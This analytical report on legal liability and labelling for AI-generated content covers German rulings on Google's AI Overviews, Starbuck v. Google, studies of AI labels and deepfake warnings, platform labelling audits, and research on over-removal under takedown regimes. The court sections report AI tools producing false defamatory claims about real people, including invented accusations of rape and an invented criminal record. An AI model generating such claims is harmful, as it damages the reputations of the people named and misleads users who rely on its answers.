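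The Munich ruling doesn't clearly require Google to check every overview in advance. The judges suggested that the duty to check might reasonably begin only when somebody complains, but they didn't have to decide this because the publishers had complained. Google said the complaints didn't reveal an obvious violation, and the judges answered that it should have compared the overview with its sources anyway, since it could easily do so. Eight days after the first complaint, a search still produced an overview with similar main points. The overview had changed by the time of the hearing, but the judges still granted the injunction because Google had not made a binding promise to prevent the old claims from returning.

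This partly answers the argument about volume. Nobody can read a million answers a day, but a company can compare one disputed answer with the pages listed beside it. A chatbot that answers only from its training data would be harder to check this way.

### "Check it yourself"

At the hearing, Google argued that users could follow the links to check an overview, and generally knew not to trust AI-generated information blindly. The judges accepted that this might be true, but held that a publisher usually remains liable for a false statement even if readers could have discovered the truth by doing more research. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines. If a front page calls the builder a fraudster, he can sue over the headline even if the article on page five clears him, because many people read only the front page.

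An overview is also complete in itself, and the judges found no indication in these overviews that the content might be unreliable, so users had no reason to check it. Google disclosed in the heading that AI had made the overview, but not that it might be wrong. The ruling therefore doesn't settle what effect a prominent accuracy warning would have had. The comparison with headlines suggests that a warning on another page or behind a menu would not have been enough.

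The judges added that the overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to treat them as unreliable and read all the linked pages. A company that relies on a general warning can't easily advertise a tool as a way to save time and also expect users to repeat the tool's work. This argument is weaker for a tool that helps people find leads, such as one that gives a journalist a list of court cases to look up.

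Google said it would appeal, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026). The company told The Decoder that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and not the way AI Overviews work in general (*Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*).

### The Berlin ruling on perfume

Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court rejected a claim about the same feature. A perfume distributor wanted to stop Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode, a chatbot-like version of search, from naming its branded perfumes when users asked for cheaper imitations. The distributor relied on trade mark and competition law, and did not allege that the answers damaged its reputation with false statements.

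Under EU trade mark law, the distributor had to show that Google was using the brand names in its own commercial communication. LG Berlin II's *Urteil vom 01.06.2026* (2026) held that it was not. The judges thought a reasonably attentive user understands an AI Overview as a new format for search results and doesn't expect Google to write content of its own. They didn't require Google to add a disclaimer, because the links and previews made this clear enough. They also considered that Google supplied only the technical framework, while information published by others determined the answers' content. The EU's Court of Justice similarly held in 2010 that Google doesn't itself use a trade mark merely by letting advertisers buy it as a search keyword.

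The competition claim failed because a search engine and a perfume distributor don't compete, and the judges saw no evidence that Google favoured imitation sellers who advertised with it. The distributor had made clear that it was not asking whether Google had wrongly failed to act after a complaint, so the Berlin ruling doesn't address that question, which the Munich judges considered in detail.

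The two courts seem to disagree about control. The Munich judges emphasised that only Google can influence the algorithms, while the Berlin judges found that Google doesn't steer the content of the answers. Both are right in a way, since Google designs the system but doesn't decide what each answer will be. SKW Schwarz, another German law firm, argues in *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) that the rulings needn't contradict each other, because the Berlin perfume answers largely stayed within the search results while the Munich overviews went beyond them. If an overview called the builder a defendant when every linked page called him a witness, the Munich reasoning would apply. If it accurately summarised a local blog that had lied about him, Google's position would be closer to the one in Berlin, and the builder could sue the blogger.

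Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach, and finds some support for it in the EU's Code of Practice on AI-generated content, which concentrates on transparency and doesn't treat AI providers as having authored everything their models produce. But the Code covers marking and labelling, and wasn't meant to settle who is liable for defamation. The AI Act's preamble states that the duty to label content should not influence decisions about whether it is illegal, and the European Commission takes the same view. So in the EU, a company can't argue that labelling its false overview as AI-made makes it lawful.

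### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, an American conservative activist, is suing Google in Delaware over 22 statements that he attributes to its AI tools. They include invented accusations of rape and an invented criminal record. In December 2023 and February 2024 he had complained publicly about false statements by Bard, an earlier Google chatbot, and on 31 July and 12 August 2025 he had written to Google's legal department. All 22 statements came after those letters.

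Google asked the court to dismiss the case at the outset, relying partly on *Walters v. OpenAI*. It argued that its accuracy warnings meant no reasonable person would have believed the statements and that Google had not acted with malice. Judge Adams (2026) refused in July 2026, in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Nothing in the case file showed what the warnings said, how prominent they were or whether people asking about Starbuck had seen them, so the judge left their effect to be decided later. Adams also pointed out that Cason had decided *Walters* after both sides had gathered evidence, and that Delaware law does not require proof that a recipient believed the statement.

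The decision is less of a victory for Starbuck than it may appear. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss has to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, and in Delaware the case continues if the plaintiff could possibly win. Starbuck alleges, for example, that Google's AI, when prompted, generated a statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was relying on a system he accuses of constantly making things up, but Adams allowed the allegation because it could conceivably be true.

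The judge did not find that anybody at Google knew the statements were false, and did not rule that warnings are no defence. Adams did not decide whether AI output can be defamatory, because Google had assumed this for the purposes of the motion. The Georgia court had similarly refused to dismiss Walters's case in January 2024, 16 months before it ruled for OpenAI. Because the order doesn't end the case, Google would normally need special permission to appeal now.

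Starbuck's letters could matter more than the warnings. Courts usually judge a publisher's fault at the moment of publication, as Quinn Emanuel notes, so a complaint about yesterday's newspaper can't prove that the editor knew of the error when it was printed. A chatbot writes a new answer for each user, and each answer given after a complaint is arguably a new publication by a company that has already been told about the mistake. A general warning is then a poor defence, because the company knows which claim is false and users don't. Starbuck will still have to prove that the letters identified the statements he is suing over and reached the people responsible for the system.

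Some disputes leave court before a judge can rule on these questions. Starbuck settled an earlier case against Meta in August 2025. In Battle v. Microsoft, an aerospace educator sued because Bing had merged his biography with that of a convicted terrorist with a similar name. The court sent the dispute to arbitration in October 2024, so it may never produce a public precedent.

The lawsuit by Wolf River Electric, the Minnesota solar company, would be a better test of warnings than Walters. Google's overview reached the general public instead of one sceptical journalist, and it listed sources that made the false claim look reliable. The company says customers cancelled contracts, and it is claiming between $110 million and $210 million. A federal court returned the case to the Minnesota state courts in January 2026. If Google relies on a warning there, it will matter whether customers noticed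 the warning and whether it gave them reason to doubt the overview.

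## What labels change in readers and in producers

If Wolf River Electric's lawsuit reaches a jury, the jurors may have to guess how its customers interpreted Google's warnings. Researchers have run experiments on similar notices, labels disclosing that AI made a text, picture or video. Most of these experiments find that labels make people slightly more doubtful of both true and false content. There is much less evidence on whether a duty to label changes what publishers and creators make.

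### Belief in labelled content

The best sample comes from a British panel recruited at random from postal addresses, whereas most earlier studies relied on volunteers. In mid-2024, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt showed 3,861 of the panel's members a mock BBC article about universal basic income, a proposal to pay everyone a regular sum (*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, 2025). For half the readers, the article ended with a line stating that ChatGPT had generated it, next to a small "AI" icon. These readers rated it 0.163 points less accurate on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the scale's range. They were also less interested in the policy, but they supported it just as much and were no more worried about misinformation in general.

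Half the sample had first read a short explanation of generative AI. The researchers expected this to strengthen the label's effect, but it weakened it. Just over half of the people asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI, so the distrust may partly reflect unfamiliarity and may shrink as people get used to AI.

Everyone in that experiment read about the same policy, so the results can't show whether labels help people tell true claims from false ones. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. Each person saw 24 social media posts and judged whether each post's claim was true. Half the posts had AI-generated pictures and half had human-made ones, and half of each set made a false claim. One group saw no labels, and another saw a label on every AI picture. In a third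 group, some AI pictures had no label and some human-made ones were wrongly labeled.

Labels made people slightly more likely to reject false claims illustrated by AI pictures. People rejected these claims 84.9% of the time when the picture had a label and 82.1% of the time when it didn't. But the groups that saw labels were also less likely to believe true claims with AI pictures, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made pictures.

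Overall, labels made people very slightly worse at telling true from false. The researchers calculated a sensitivity score, d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H and F are the shares of true and false claims a person believes, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Somebody who believes true and false claims equally often scores zero. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. For a person as sceptical as the average participant, 0.47 means believing about 41% of the true claims and 24% of the false ones, while 0.41 means about 40% and 25%. The difference is only just statistically significant, but supporters of labels as a defence against misinformation would have hoped for an improvement.

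The participants seem to have mistaken the label for a sign that the claim was false. Still, 76% wanted labels on real platforms and 14% were against them.

### What people infer from a missing label

The extra belief in false claims with human-made pictures suggests that some people treat a missing label as a sign of truth. Psychologists had already seen this with fact-checking labels, where people can assume that any post without a warning has passed a check. A false story written by a human could therefore gain credibility from the labels on the AI stories around it. If the regional news site labels its AI-written weather reports, and a reporter wrongly names the builder as a defendant in her own article, readers might trust her article a little more because it has no label.

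This is less certain for text than for pictures. In an earlier experiment on news headlines, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) found labels reduced trust in true headlines and in headlines written by people, because readers assumed AI had done all the work. But they found no extra trust in unlabelled headlines. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that pictures may affect people differently from text.

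### Persuasion

A label might still make people more resistant to propaganda. For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message supporting one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Everyone rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

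The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points. Compared with no label, the AI label changed this by 0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. The label is therefore unlikely to have removed more than about 18% of the messages' effect. People did notice the label, since 95% of those who saw it believed it.

There are reasons to be cautious about these results. The researchers chose topics on which few people had firm opinions, and they used the label "expert AI model", which is more flattering than most labels would be. Also, 31% of the group without a label guessed that AI had written the message, so the comparison wasn't purely between people who knew the source and people who didn't.

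An earlier review, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), describes mixed results. In one experiment, people judged arguments attributed to AI significantly less persuasive than identical arguments attributed to humans, especially human experts. But people can think poorly of an argument and still move towards its conclusion, and Gallegos and colleagues measured that movement. Their results suggest that many readers would have been just as persuaded by the Iranian operators' articles if they had been labelled as AI-written. A label naming the government behind the articles might have had a different effect, but AI labels don't identify the sponsor.

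### Deepfakes that viewers know are fake

The AI Act relies most heavily on labels for deepfakes, which must be labelled even if an editor has approved them. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested how well a warning works when viewers can't miss it. They made a one-minute deepfake in which a fictional local official, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, admits taking a bribe. Viewers then rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to 3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning "impossible to say".

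In the second of three experiments, which had 275 participants, viewers who saw the deepfake confession without a warning gave an average rating of 2.14. Those warned that the video was a deepfake gave 0.62, and those who saw a version with the confession hidden by background noise gave −0.29. The warning therefore removed about 63% of the confession's effect.

Some people presumably didn't believe the warning, but that doesn't explain the whole result. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 warned viewers said they thought the video was fake. They still gave an average guilt rating of 0.87, compared with −0.40 from viewers who hadn't heard the confession. Results were similar in the third experiment, which had 223 participants and used a deepfake of a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat.

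The study's main weakness is that the official doesn't exist. Filmgoers can conclude that a character is guilty while knowing the story is made up, and some participants may have reasoned the same way. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule this out.

The warnings also affected how viewers judged real footage. When the researchers wrongly labeled a genuine recording a deepfake, the guilt rating fell from 2.18 to 1.29. Even a general reminder that deepfakes exist lowered it to 1.49, although it didn't make viewers more likely to call the recording fake. Either warning could therefore help a politician who was filmed taking a real bribe. The general reminder resembles a chatbot's accuracy warning.

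Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, used larger samples and a situation closer to the builder's. In each of two experiments, they gave 1,250 people in Britain a report of a hit-and-run accident, and most of them then watched an AI-generated witness accuse a local politician of being the driver. The warning went further than an ordinary label by adding that the content was "likely to be false". Warned viewers still thought the politician guiltier than people who had never seen the video. In the second experiment, some viewers also heard that the witness was a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. Together, the warning and this description removed only about half of the video's effect, so a label helps the person accused much less than getting the video taken down.

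### Labels that people miss or misread

Viewers in the deepfake experiments had to look at the warning before the video started, but labels on real platforms are easier to miss. For *Signals of Provenance* (2025), Ide, Park and colleagues interviewed 28 people, 13 of them blind or with low vision, as they went through AI-generated posts. Both groups often overlooked the platforms' labels and relied more on titles and comments. Blind participants had particular trouble because many labels depend on visual cues.

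A more detailed notice might correct the assumption that AI did everything, but it can also mislead. Kusters, Prajod and colleagues (2026), in *More Human or More AI?*, tested four ways of showing 32 readers how a journalist and an AI system had shared the work on an article. A plain sentence was the least effective. A timeline organised by who did what made AI's part in mostly human articles look larger than it was, while a timeline organised by task made mostly AI-written articles seem more human. A newsroom could choose the design that made it look best and still give only accurate information.

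### The price of admitting it

Labels also affect the people who use them. According to *Unspectacular Feed*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) found across 13 experiments that disclosing AI use reduced trust in the person who disclosed it. This happened whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, so a legal duty to disclose doesn't prevent the loss of trust.

This gives a publisher a reason to say nothing, particularly if its competitors do the same. *Unspectacular Feed* describes a producer for a Korean broadcaster's finance magazine on Instagram who used AI to extend pictures to fit the layout. The producer didn't disclose it, partly out of fear that viewers would assume AI had made the whole post and scroll past. That is only one person's account, but the fear is consistent with Altay and Gilardi's findings about headlines. In another experiment that *Unspectacular Feed* summarises, people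 preferred detailed disclosures about AI in news, but these lowered their trust and their willingness to subscribe. One clear benefit of the disclosures was that people checked the sources more often.

The evidence is less clear on how much a label reduces a post's audience on a real platform. Some studies have found that people engage less with labelled posts. But *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), an audit of TikTok and Instagram, found no statistically significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI posts on TikTok.

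Few producers disclose voluntarily, as Russell and colleagues found with American newspapers. Platform rules raise the rate, but it stays well short of full compliance. TikTok requires creators to disclose realistic AI content. An August 2025 audit by AI Forensics examined TikTok accounts that automated their posting of AI content. Creators had labelled 30% of the posts and mentioned AI in the caption of another 12%, while TikTok had labelled 1%.

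### How often platforms apply the label

By finding AI content themselves, platforms could make it less attractive for creators to leave it undisclosed. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined the policies of 40 social media platforms in spring 2025 and found that just over two-thirds explicitly addressed AI content. But in June 2025, *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* found that 58% of AI content in its first TikTok sample and 41% in its second had no label. On Instagram, three of 13 AI posts had a label. Creators had added almost all the labels, and the audit found only one that the platform had added.

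The most recent audit is the source of the widely repeated figure that platforms label only 61% of marked uploads. On 21 September 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, used ten AI tools to make 17 realistic pictures and videos of a person walking down a street. They posted these to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, which allowed 59 uploads, and checked for labels 24 hours later. The platforms had labelled 36 of the 59, or 61%. Two of the 17 files, both from the same tool, had a visible watermark but no machine-readable mark. Without those two files, the platforms labelled 34 of 52 uploads, or 65%.

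| Platform | Test uploads that the platform labelled | Labels on public posts that viewers see without opening the description | Labels on public posts that creators added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | 60% | 42% |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 | 100% | 37% |
| X | 7 of 17 | 100% | Unknown |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 | 82% | Unknown |

All four platforms labelled every file from Google's Gemini, so each can act on at least some marks. TikTok and YouTube labelled none of OpenAI's files, while Instagram and X labelled all of them. When the researchers downloaded their own posts, most of the original marks were gone, so the next platform to receive those files would have had less to detect.

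The researchers left the marks in place for this test, which made labeling easier for the platforms. Someone who wants to deceive people can remove them. To see what happens to such content, Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 public posts and had three experts examine 500 of them. Among posts found with search words such as "war", "flood" and "trump", the experts identified 43 deepfakes, and only 14 (33%) had a platform label. The deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views.

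With only 43 deepfakes, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere between about 20% and 47%. The experts also counted only content with clear signs of manipulation, so they may have missed the best fakes. The audit took place before the December deadline for older AI systems to mark their output, so rates may improve. But the AI Act's duty to label deepfakes doesn't cover people acting in a purely personal capacity, who post a lot of what appears on these platforms.

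A low labelling rate could do harm beyond leaving some fakes undetected. If viewers take a missing label as a sign that a video is real, the 29 unlabelled deepfakes may have been more convincing than they would have been on a platform with no labels.

### A model of who discloses

*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study how a platform's disclosure rule affects creators who can hide their use of AI. Each creator makes one item, by hand or with AI. A handmade item brings in 1 unit of revenue and costs *c* to make. An AI item costs a fraction δ of that and is worth *v*, so *v* = 1 means viewers find it just as engaging. The platform keeps a share *r* of the revenue.

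An AI label reduces the item's value to *fv*, where *f* is between 0 and 1. It varies among creators, since the followers of a war photographer will probably mind AI more than the followers of a cartoon channel. The platform detects AI with probability β. A creator who hides it and is found out loses further trust, which multiplies the item's value by *k*, and pays a penalty *p*. Creators compare three profits:

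- By hand: (1 − *r*) − *c*
- AI with a label: (1 − *r*)*fv* − δ*c*
- AI without disclosure: (1 − *r*)[β(*fkv* − *p*) + (1 − β)*v*] − δ*c*

Producing an item with AI costs the same whether or not the creator labels it, so a creator who uses AI will label the item only if *fv* is larger than the expression in square brackets. With the values used in the paper's charts (*r* = 0.3, *c* = 0.5, β = 0.6 and *k* = 0.8), and assuming *v* = 1 and δ = 0.5, a creator who faces no penalty gains from disclosure only if the item keeps at least 77% of its value after labelling. Other creators who use AI do better by hiding it, because the platform misses four items in ten.

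| Platform's rule | Made by hand | AI, not disclosed | AI, disclosed by the creator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to disclose, the platform labels what it detects | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Duty to disclose, no penalty | 51% | 26% | 23% |
| Duty to disclose, penalty of 0.11 or more | 64% | 0% | 36% |

In this example, an enforced duty to label cuts the share of AI items from 60% to 36%, because some creators would rather work by hand than label their work as AI-generated. The platform's income rises by about 5%, while the creators' total profit falls by about 11%.

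Wu and colleagues find that a platform gains from a disclosure rule only when both the value of AI content and the money it saves are moderate. When AI content is very good, the platform earns more by dropping the penalty, and then by dropping the rule. Disclosure always makes AI use more visible and reduces the creators' total profit. It raises the average quality of content only if AI items are worse than handmade ones.

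"Optimal" in the paper's title means most profitable for the platform. Quality means how much viewers engage, so an invented fraud charge against the builder could count as high-quality content. Nobody in the model can check an item for errors or sue. The model also assumes that a label never increases an item's value. If labels hurt creators as little as the TikTok audit suggests, creators would have hardly any reason to hide their use of AI.

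The detection assumption is probably too generous as well. The model requires the platform to be right more than half the time, and the upload test roughly supports this for files with their marks intact. But only a third of the deepfakes in the audit had labels, and some of those labels may have come from the creators. With a detection rate of one-third and no penalty, creators in the example would disclose only if their items kept at least 91% of their value.

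### Whether the content itself gets more accurate

The experiments on readers and viewers compare labelled and unlabelled versions of the same content. This is the right way to isolate a label's effect on an audience, but it can't show whether a publisher that has to label its articles takes more care over them. Hardly any research has measured the effect on publishers.

Mandatory labels may give publishers little reason to check what AI writes. Readers discount accurate AI content along with false content when it is labeled, so a publisher that must label all its AI-written articles wouldn't win back their trust by checking them. New York's bill would have this effect on text that isn't eligible for copyright. The EU's exception gives publishers more reason to check, because a site that has its articles reviewed can avoid the label and the loss of trust. Keeping readers' trust may help pay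 for the review.

Researchers could test this by counting errors on comparable news sites before and after a labelling duty takes effect, and the EU's duty has applied since August. But errors are rare, so the study would have to be large. In the example of the regional news site, only 2% of the AI-written articles contain a false accusation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 1.5%, researchers would have to fact-check about 10,800 articles from before the duty and as many from after it. A study of the site's court reports could be smaller, because 7.5% of them contain a false accusation. About 1,500 from each period would give the same chance of detecting a fall to 5%.

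## What liability and immunity did to content moderation

Researchers have not yet compared publishers' errors before and after a labelling duty, but they have studied for more than twenty years how liability affects businesses that carry other people's words. Justice Brennan and Judge Wilkinson predicted that fear of liability would lead booksellers and websites to drop lawful material along with the unlawful, though neither had data. Studies of complaints to hosting companies mostly support this prediction. A study of a German hate speech law suggests that liability can also prevent violence.

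A host has become more careful only if it removes unlawful posts without also removing lawful ones, but most of these studies measure only one kind of removal.

### Copyright complaints

American copyright law protects websites and search engines that act promptly on complaints. To find out how good the complaints were, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, worked with a team of law students to check 1,826 removal requests by hand. They chose these at random from 108 million in a public archive, covering six months of 2013.

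In 4.2% of the requests, the material plainly wasn't the copyrighted work. The British record industry's trade body, for instance, reported a film called *The House of Usher* as a pirated recording by the singer Usher. If the sample is representative, the archive contains about 4.5 million such mistakes. Altogether, 28.4% of the requests raised some doubt about their validity.

Some of the doubtful 28.4% of requests may still have targeted pirated copies. More than half of them had a problem with the legal formalities, usually because they didn't clearly identify the work or the copy, and over two-thirds of all requests concerned file-sharing or file-search sites. On the other hand, the reviewers generally gave the complainant the benefit of the doubt in the 26% of cases where they could no longer see the material.

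Google acted on 97.5% of the requests it received, according to TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”*. If that rate held for the sample, Google refused at most 2.5% of the requests. Even if every request it refused was questionable, it must still have granted at least nine in ten of the questionable ones.

Urban and colleagues acknowledge that their percentages may not apply to other companies, because almost all the requests concerned Google's web search. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* attacks the study for this limitation and, in its title, for its funding. Urban and colleagues received money from Google but say the company had no influence on the work and didn't see the results before publication.

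Automated systems sent nearly all the web search complaints, while individuals and small businesses sent most of the complaints about Google's image search. Of the image search complaints, 70.2% were doubtful. One person had sent more than half of the image search complaints, all probably invalid, but even without hers, 36.8% were doubtful. This matters for defamation because many complainants would be individuals like the builder.

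Interviews with nearly three dozen online services and complainants help explain why so many doubtful requests succeed. A service that leaves infringing material online can owe up to $150,000 per work, while a person who sends a false complaint owes only provable damages. Four services told Urban and colleagues that they removed everything they were asked to. Another had a board to review difficult complaints, and described rejecting one as "betting the company". Services that depended on loyal communities were more willing to refuse, because wrongful removals drive their users away.

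### False complaints sent as a test

In 2003, three researchers at Oxford posted part of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, which is long out of copyright, on a British and an American website. They then sent both hosts false copyright complaints from an invented Mill foundation. The British host removed the page within 24 hours. The American host first asked for a declaration that the complaint was made in good faith, and the researchers stopped there.

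In *The Multatuli Project*, Nas (2004) repeated the test with ten Dutch internet providers for the digital rights group Bits of Freedom. She posted an 1871 text by the Dutch author Multatuli, with a note that it was in the public domain. She then posed as a legal advisor and claimed the copyright from a free Hotmail address. Seven providers took the text down, one within three hours.

Only two of the other three had a good reason for leaving it up. UPC doubted that the complainant represented anyone, and XS4ALL noticed that the author had died in 1887. The third, Freeler, never dealt with the complaint. XS4ALL had developed a questionnaire for complainants during a long legal fight with the Church of Scientology, and two of the providers that complied used almost the same form. Both accepted answers that listed Rotterdam City Hall's telephone number as the complainant's.

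The test is small, and Nas had decided that the customer would never defend the text. Nearly all the providers told the customer about the complaint, and a real customer might well have defended it. The seven removals therefore show what hosts do when the customer doesn't defend the text.

In 2011, new rules in India gave hosts 36 hours to act on complaints about content that was "disparaging", "hateful" or likely to "harm minors in any way". The rules did not define these terms. For *Intermediary Liability in India*, Dara (2011) sent deliberately flawed complaints to seven prominent companies, and six removed more than they should have.

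One news site deleted all 15 comments under an article after Dara complained about one. Another deleted eight comments from a debate about legalising gambling, although he had named only one. A search engine replied that the rules didn't apply to it but still removed three whole websites from its results, including one that only published papers on the mathematics of gambling. In a complaint to a third news site, Dara included a comment he had written himself, which said that protesting students should not resort to violence. The site deleted that comment too, without asking its author.

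The companies may not have been in a hurry. The search engine that claimed to be exempt took five days to reply, and another took seven to remove the links. Both missed the 36-hour limit, and neither seems to have used the extra time to examine the websites. Dara kept the companies anonymous, so nobody can repeat the test on them. He also suspected that two of the search engines shared the same results, in which case the count would be five removals out of six.

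India's Supreme Court changed the system in 2015. Its Shreya Singhal ruling left decisions about illegal speech to courts and public authorities instead of platforms, according to Stanford CIS (2021), a research centre on internet law. The ruling protects users from complainants like the ones Dara invented, but not from the government. In September 2025, a court in Karnataka rejected X's challenge to official takedown notices, as Gupta (2025) describes in *How X's Failed Legal Challenge Reshapes Free Speech in India*.

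All these tests used invalid complaints, so they couldn't detect hosts that ignore valid ones. Stanford CIS keeps a list of studies of over-removal and notes that many of the researchers have a particular interest in protecting free expression. The center would like data from people harmed by online content, which might show how often hosts leave unlawful material up.

### Germany's fines for hate speech

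Germany had evidence of that problem before it passed its Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG). In early 2017, the youth protection organisation jugendschutz.net checked how platforms handled users' reports of hate crime. YouTube deleted 90% of the criminal content and Facebook 39%, while on Twitter only 1% of reports led to a deletion, according to German government figures reproduced by the Council of Europe. Germany already applied the EU rule that hosts lose their protection if they ignore illegal content they know about, but that threat was apparently too weak, at least for Twitter.

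From January 2018, NetzDG required large platforms to delete obviously illegal posts within 24 hours and threatened them with fines of up to €50 million. Critics expected platforms to delete anything doubtful, and later figures seem to prove them right. In May 2024, *An Assessment of Social Media Content Removal in France, Germany, and Sweden*, a report by the think tank The Future of Free Speech, found that between 87.5% and 99.7% of deleted comments were lawful, depending on the country and the platform. Reason reported that the figure in Germany was 99.7% on Facebook and 98.9% on YouTube. According to Leuzinger's summary of the report, the several thousand comments came from ten large pages and channels run by media companies and politicians.

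These percentages are weak evidence of the law's effect, because the researchers couldn't tell whether the platform or the page's owner had deleted a comment. If a newspaper's staff deleted 997 comments for being rude, repetitive or off topic and three for containing criminal threats, 99.7% of the deleted comments would be lawful, but the staff might have deleted all of them without NetzDG. A comparison with the same pages before 2018 would have been more informative.

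The platforms' own reports also suggest that they didn't delete whatever users complained about. In the first half of 2018, Facebook removed 21.2% of the posts reported under the law and Twitter 10.8%, according to the Counter Extremism Project's *Germany's NetzDG* (2019). The fines applied to systemic failure to delete illegal content, so a platform could make an honest mistake about one post without risking €50 million. But the low removal rates don't prove that the platforms made good decisions, since users may have reported many harmless posts. The German government's 2020 evaluation concluded that it lacked the data to judge the decisions, according to the University of Mannheim's *Data-driven Analysis of Hate Speech on German Twitter*.

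The best evidence that the law prevented harm comes from *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* by Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024). They collected tweets containing the word "refugee" and used Google software to score how offensive each one was. They then compared how the tweets of users who had posted offensive tweets before the law changed with how other users' tweets changed. The tweets of the most offensive quarter became 19% less toxic, and those of followers of the far-right party AfD became about 5% less toxic.

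They also found that anti-refugee incidents fell more after the law in towns where more people followed the AfD's Facebook page, and where the law should therefore have removed more hateful content. Incidents fell by an extra 1% for each standard deviation in followers per head, and this effect was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one. Surveys showed no improvement in social media users' attitudes to refugees, so the law probably reduced attacks by making them harder to organise rather than by changing attitudes.

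Another calculation compared Germany with a weighted mix of other countries whose hate crime had followed a similar path before NetzDG. It gives about 250 fewer hate crimes of all kinds a year. That is a large benefit, but the estimate would also include the effect of anything else that reduced hate crime only in Germany at the time. The comparison between towns is safer because the researchers could check that towns with many and few AfD followers had similar trends before the law.

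The study can't measure over-removal, however, because the researchers could collect only tweets that had not been deleted. Lower toxicity could mean that Twitter deleted criminal threats, that it deleted rude but lawful complaints about refugee policy, or that users wrote more politely. The researchers accept that a full assessment would have to include any loss of free speech. NetzDG may have prevented violent crime and also silenced some lawful speakers. A later article, *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation* (Müller and Schwarz, 2025), recommends clear, narrow rules based on existing law.

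### FOSTA and the websites that closed

In April 2018, the United States enacted FOSTA, which withdrew part of the immunity in Section 230 and made websites liable for knowingly promoting or facilitating prostitution and sex trafficking. Craigslist closed its American personal ads that March, days after the Senate passed the bill and before it became law, saying that it couldn't accept the risk to its other services. Thousands of people who had used the section for ordinary dating lost it too.

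The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, studied the results three years later. In its report *Sex Trafficking* (2021), prosecutors said they had used the new criminal offence once, against the operator of CityXGuide in June 2020, partly because other laws already worked well. Federal authorities had seized Backpage, the largest site for commercial sex and the main target of FOSTA's supporters, a few days before the President signed the law.

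Many operators then moved their sites abroad, GAO found, and prosecutors said their work had become harder, according to Filter's *Federal Watchdog*. An American court can order a company in Texas to hand over its records much more easily than it can a company overseas. OCCRP's *Online Sex Trafficking Market Has Evolved Since 2018, GAO Report Reveals* reports that officials told GAO nearly all federal cases against sex traffickers still had an online element.

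Advocates for sex workers say that FOSTA has put sex workers in danger, and saw the audit as confirmation, according to Roll Call's *Advocates for sex workers vindicated in Section 230 debate* (2021). Their reasoning is plausible, since people who can advertise online can screen clients before meeting them and have less need to work on the street. But the audit counted prosecutions, not assaults. Even with good figures on assaults, it would be hard to separate the effect of FOSTA from that of losing Backpage in the same month.

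### Australian comment sections after Voller

After Australia's High Court ruled in 2021 that media companies were publishers of readers' comments on their Facebook pages, CNN asked Facebook to switch off comments on all its Australian posts. Facebook refused but offered to help CNN disable comments one post at a time, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Australian defamation ruling threatens media companies*. CNN then made its Facebook pages unavailable in Australia.

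Other publishers could hide comments until somebody had read them. The law firm MinterEllison explains in *Landmark defamation decision* that a page owner can add a list of extremely common words to Facebook's blocking tool, which hides almost every substantive comment. Staff can then release the safe ones. This allows comments to be checked before publication, but the publisher has to pay the staff, and a small newspaper would find it cheaper to have no comments.

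News Corp Australia's chairman, Michael Miller, called for urgent reform, according to Mumbrella's *High Court upholds that media outlets are publishers of comments*. Media companies have an interest in lower liability, and their reactions don't show how many defamatory or harmless comments disappeared.

### Defamation law and newspapers

Newspapers have faced publisher liability for much longer, and the best comparison is between the United States and Australia, because defamation cases are much harder to win under American law. *Defamation law's chilling effect* (Dent and Kenyon, 2004) examined more than 1,400 newspaper articles from the two countries and found apparently defamatory allegations almost three times as often in the American ones. The difference appeared in allegations against both politicians and companies.

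So liability probably changes what newspapers print. But Dent and Kenyon compared what the articles alleged, not whether the allegations were true. The law may have made Australian editors more careful about rumours, or it may have kept them from printing true reports of corruption that they couldn't prove in court, which would have left readers worse off. Australian and American newspapers also differ in ways unrelated to defamation law, such as how many of them compete for the same stories.

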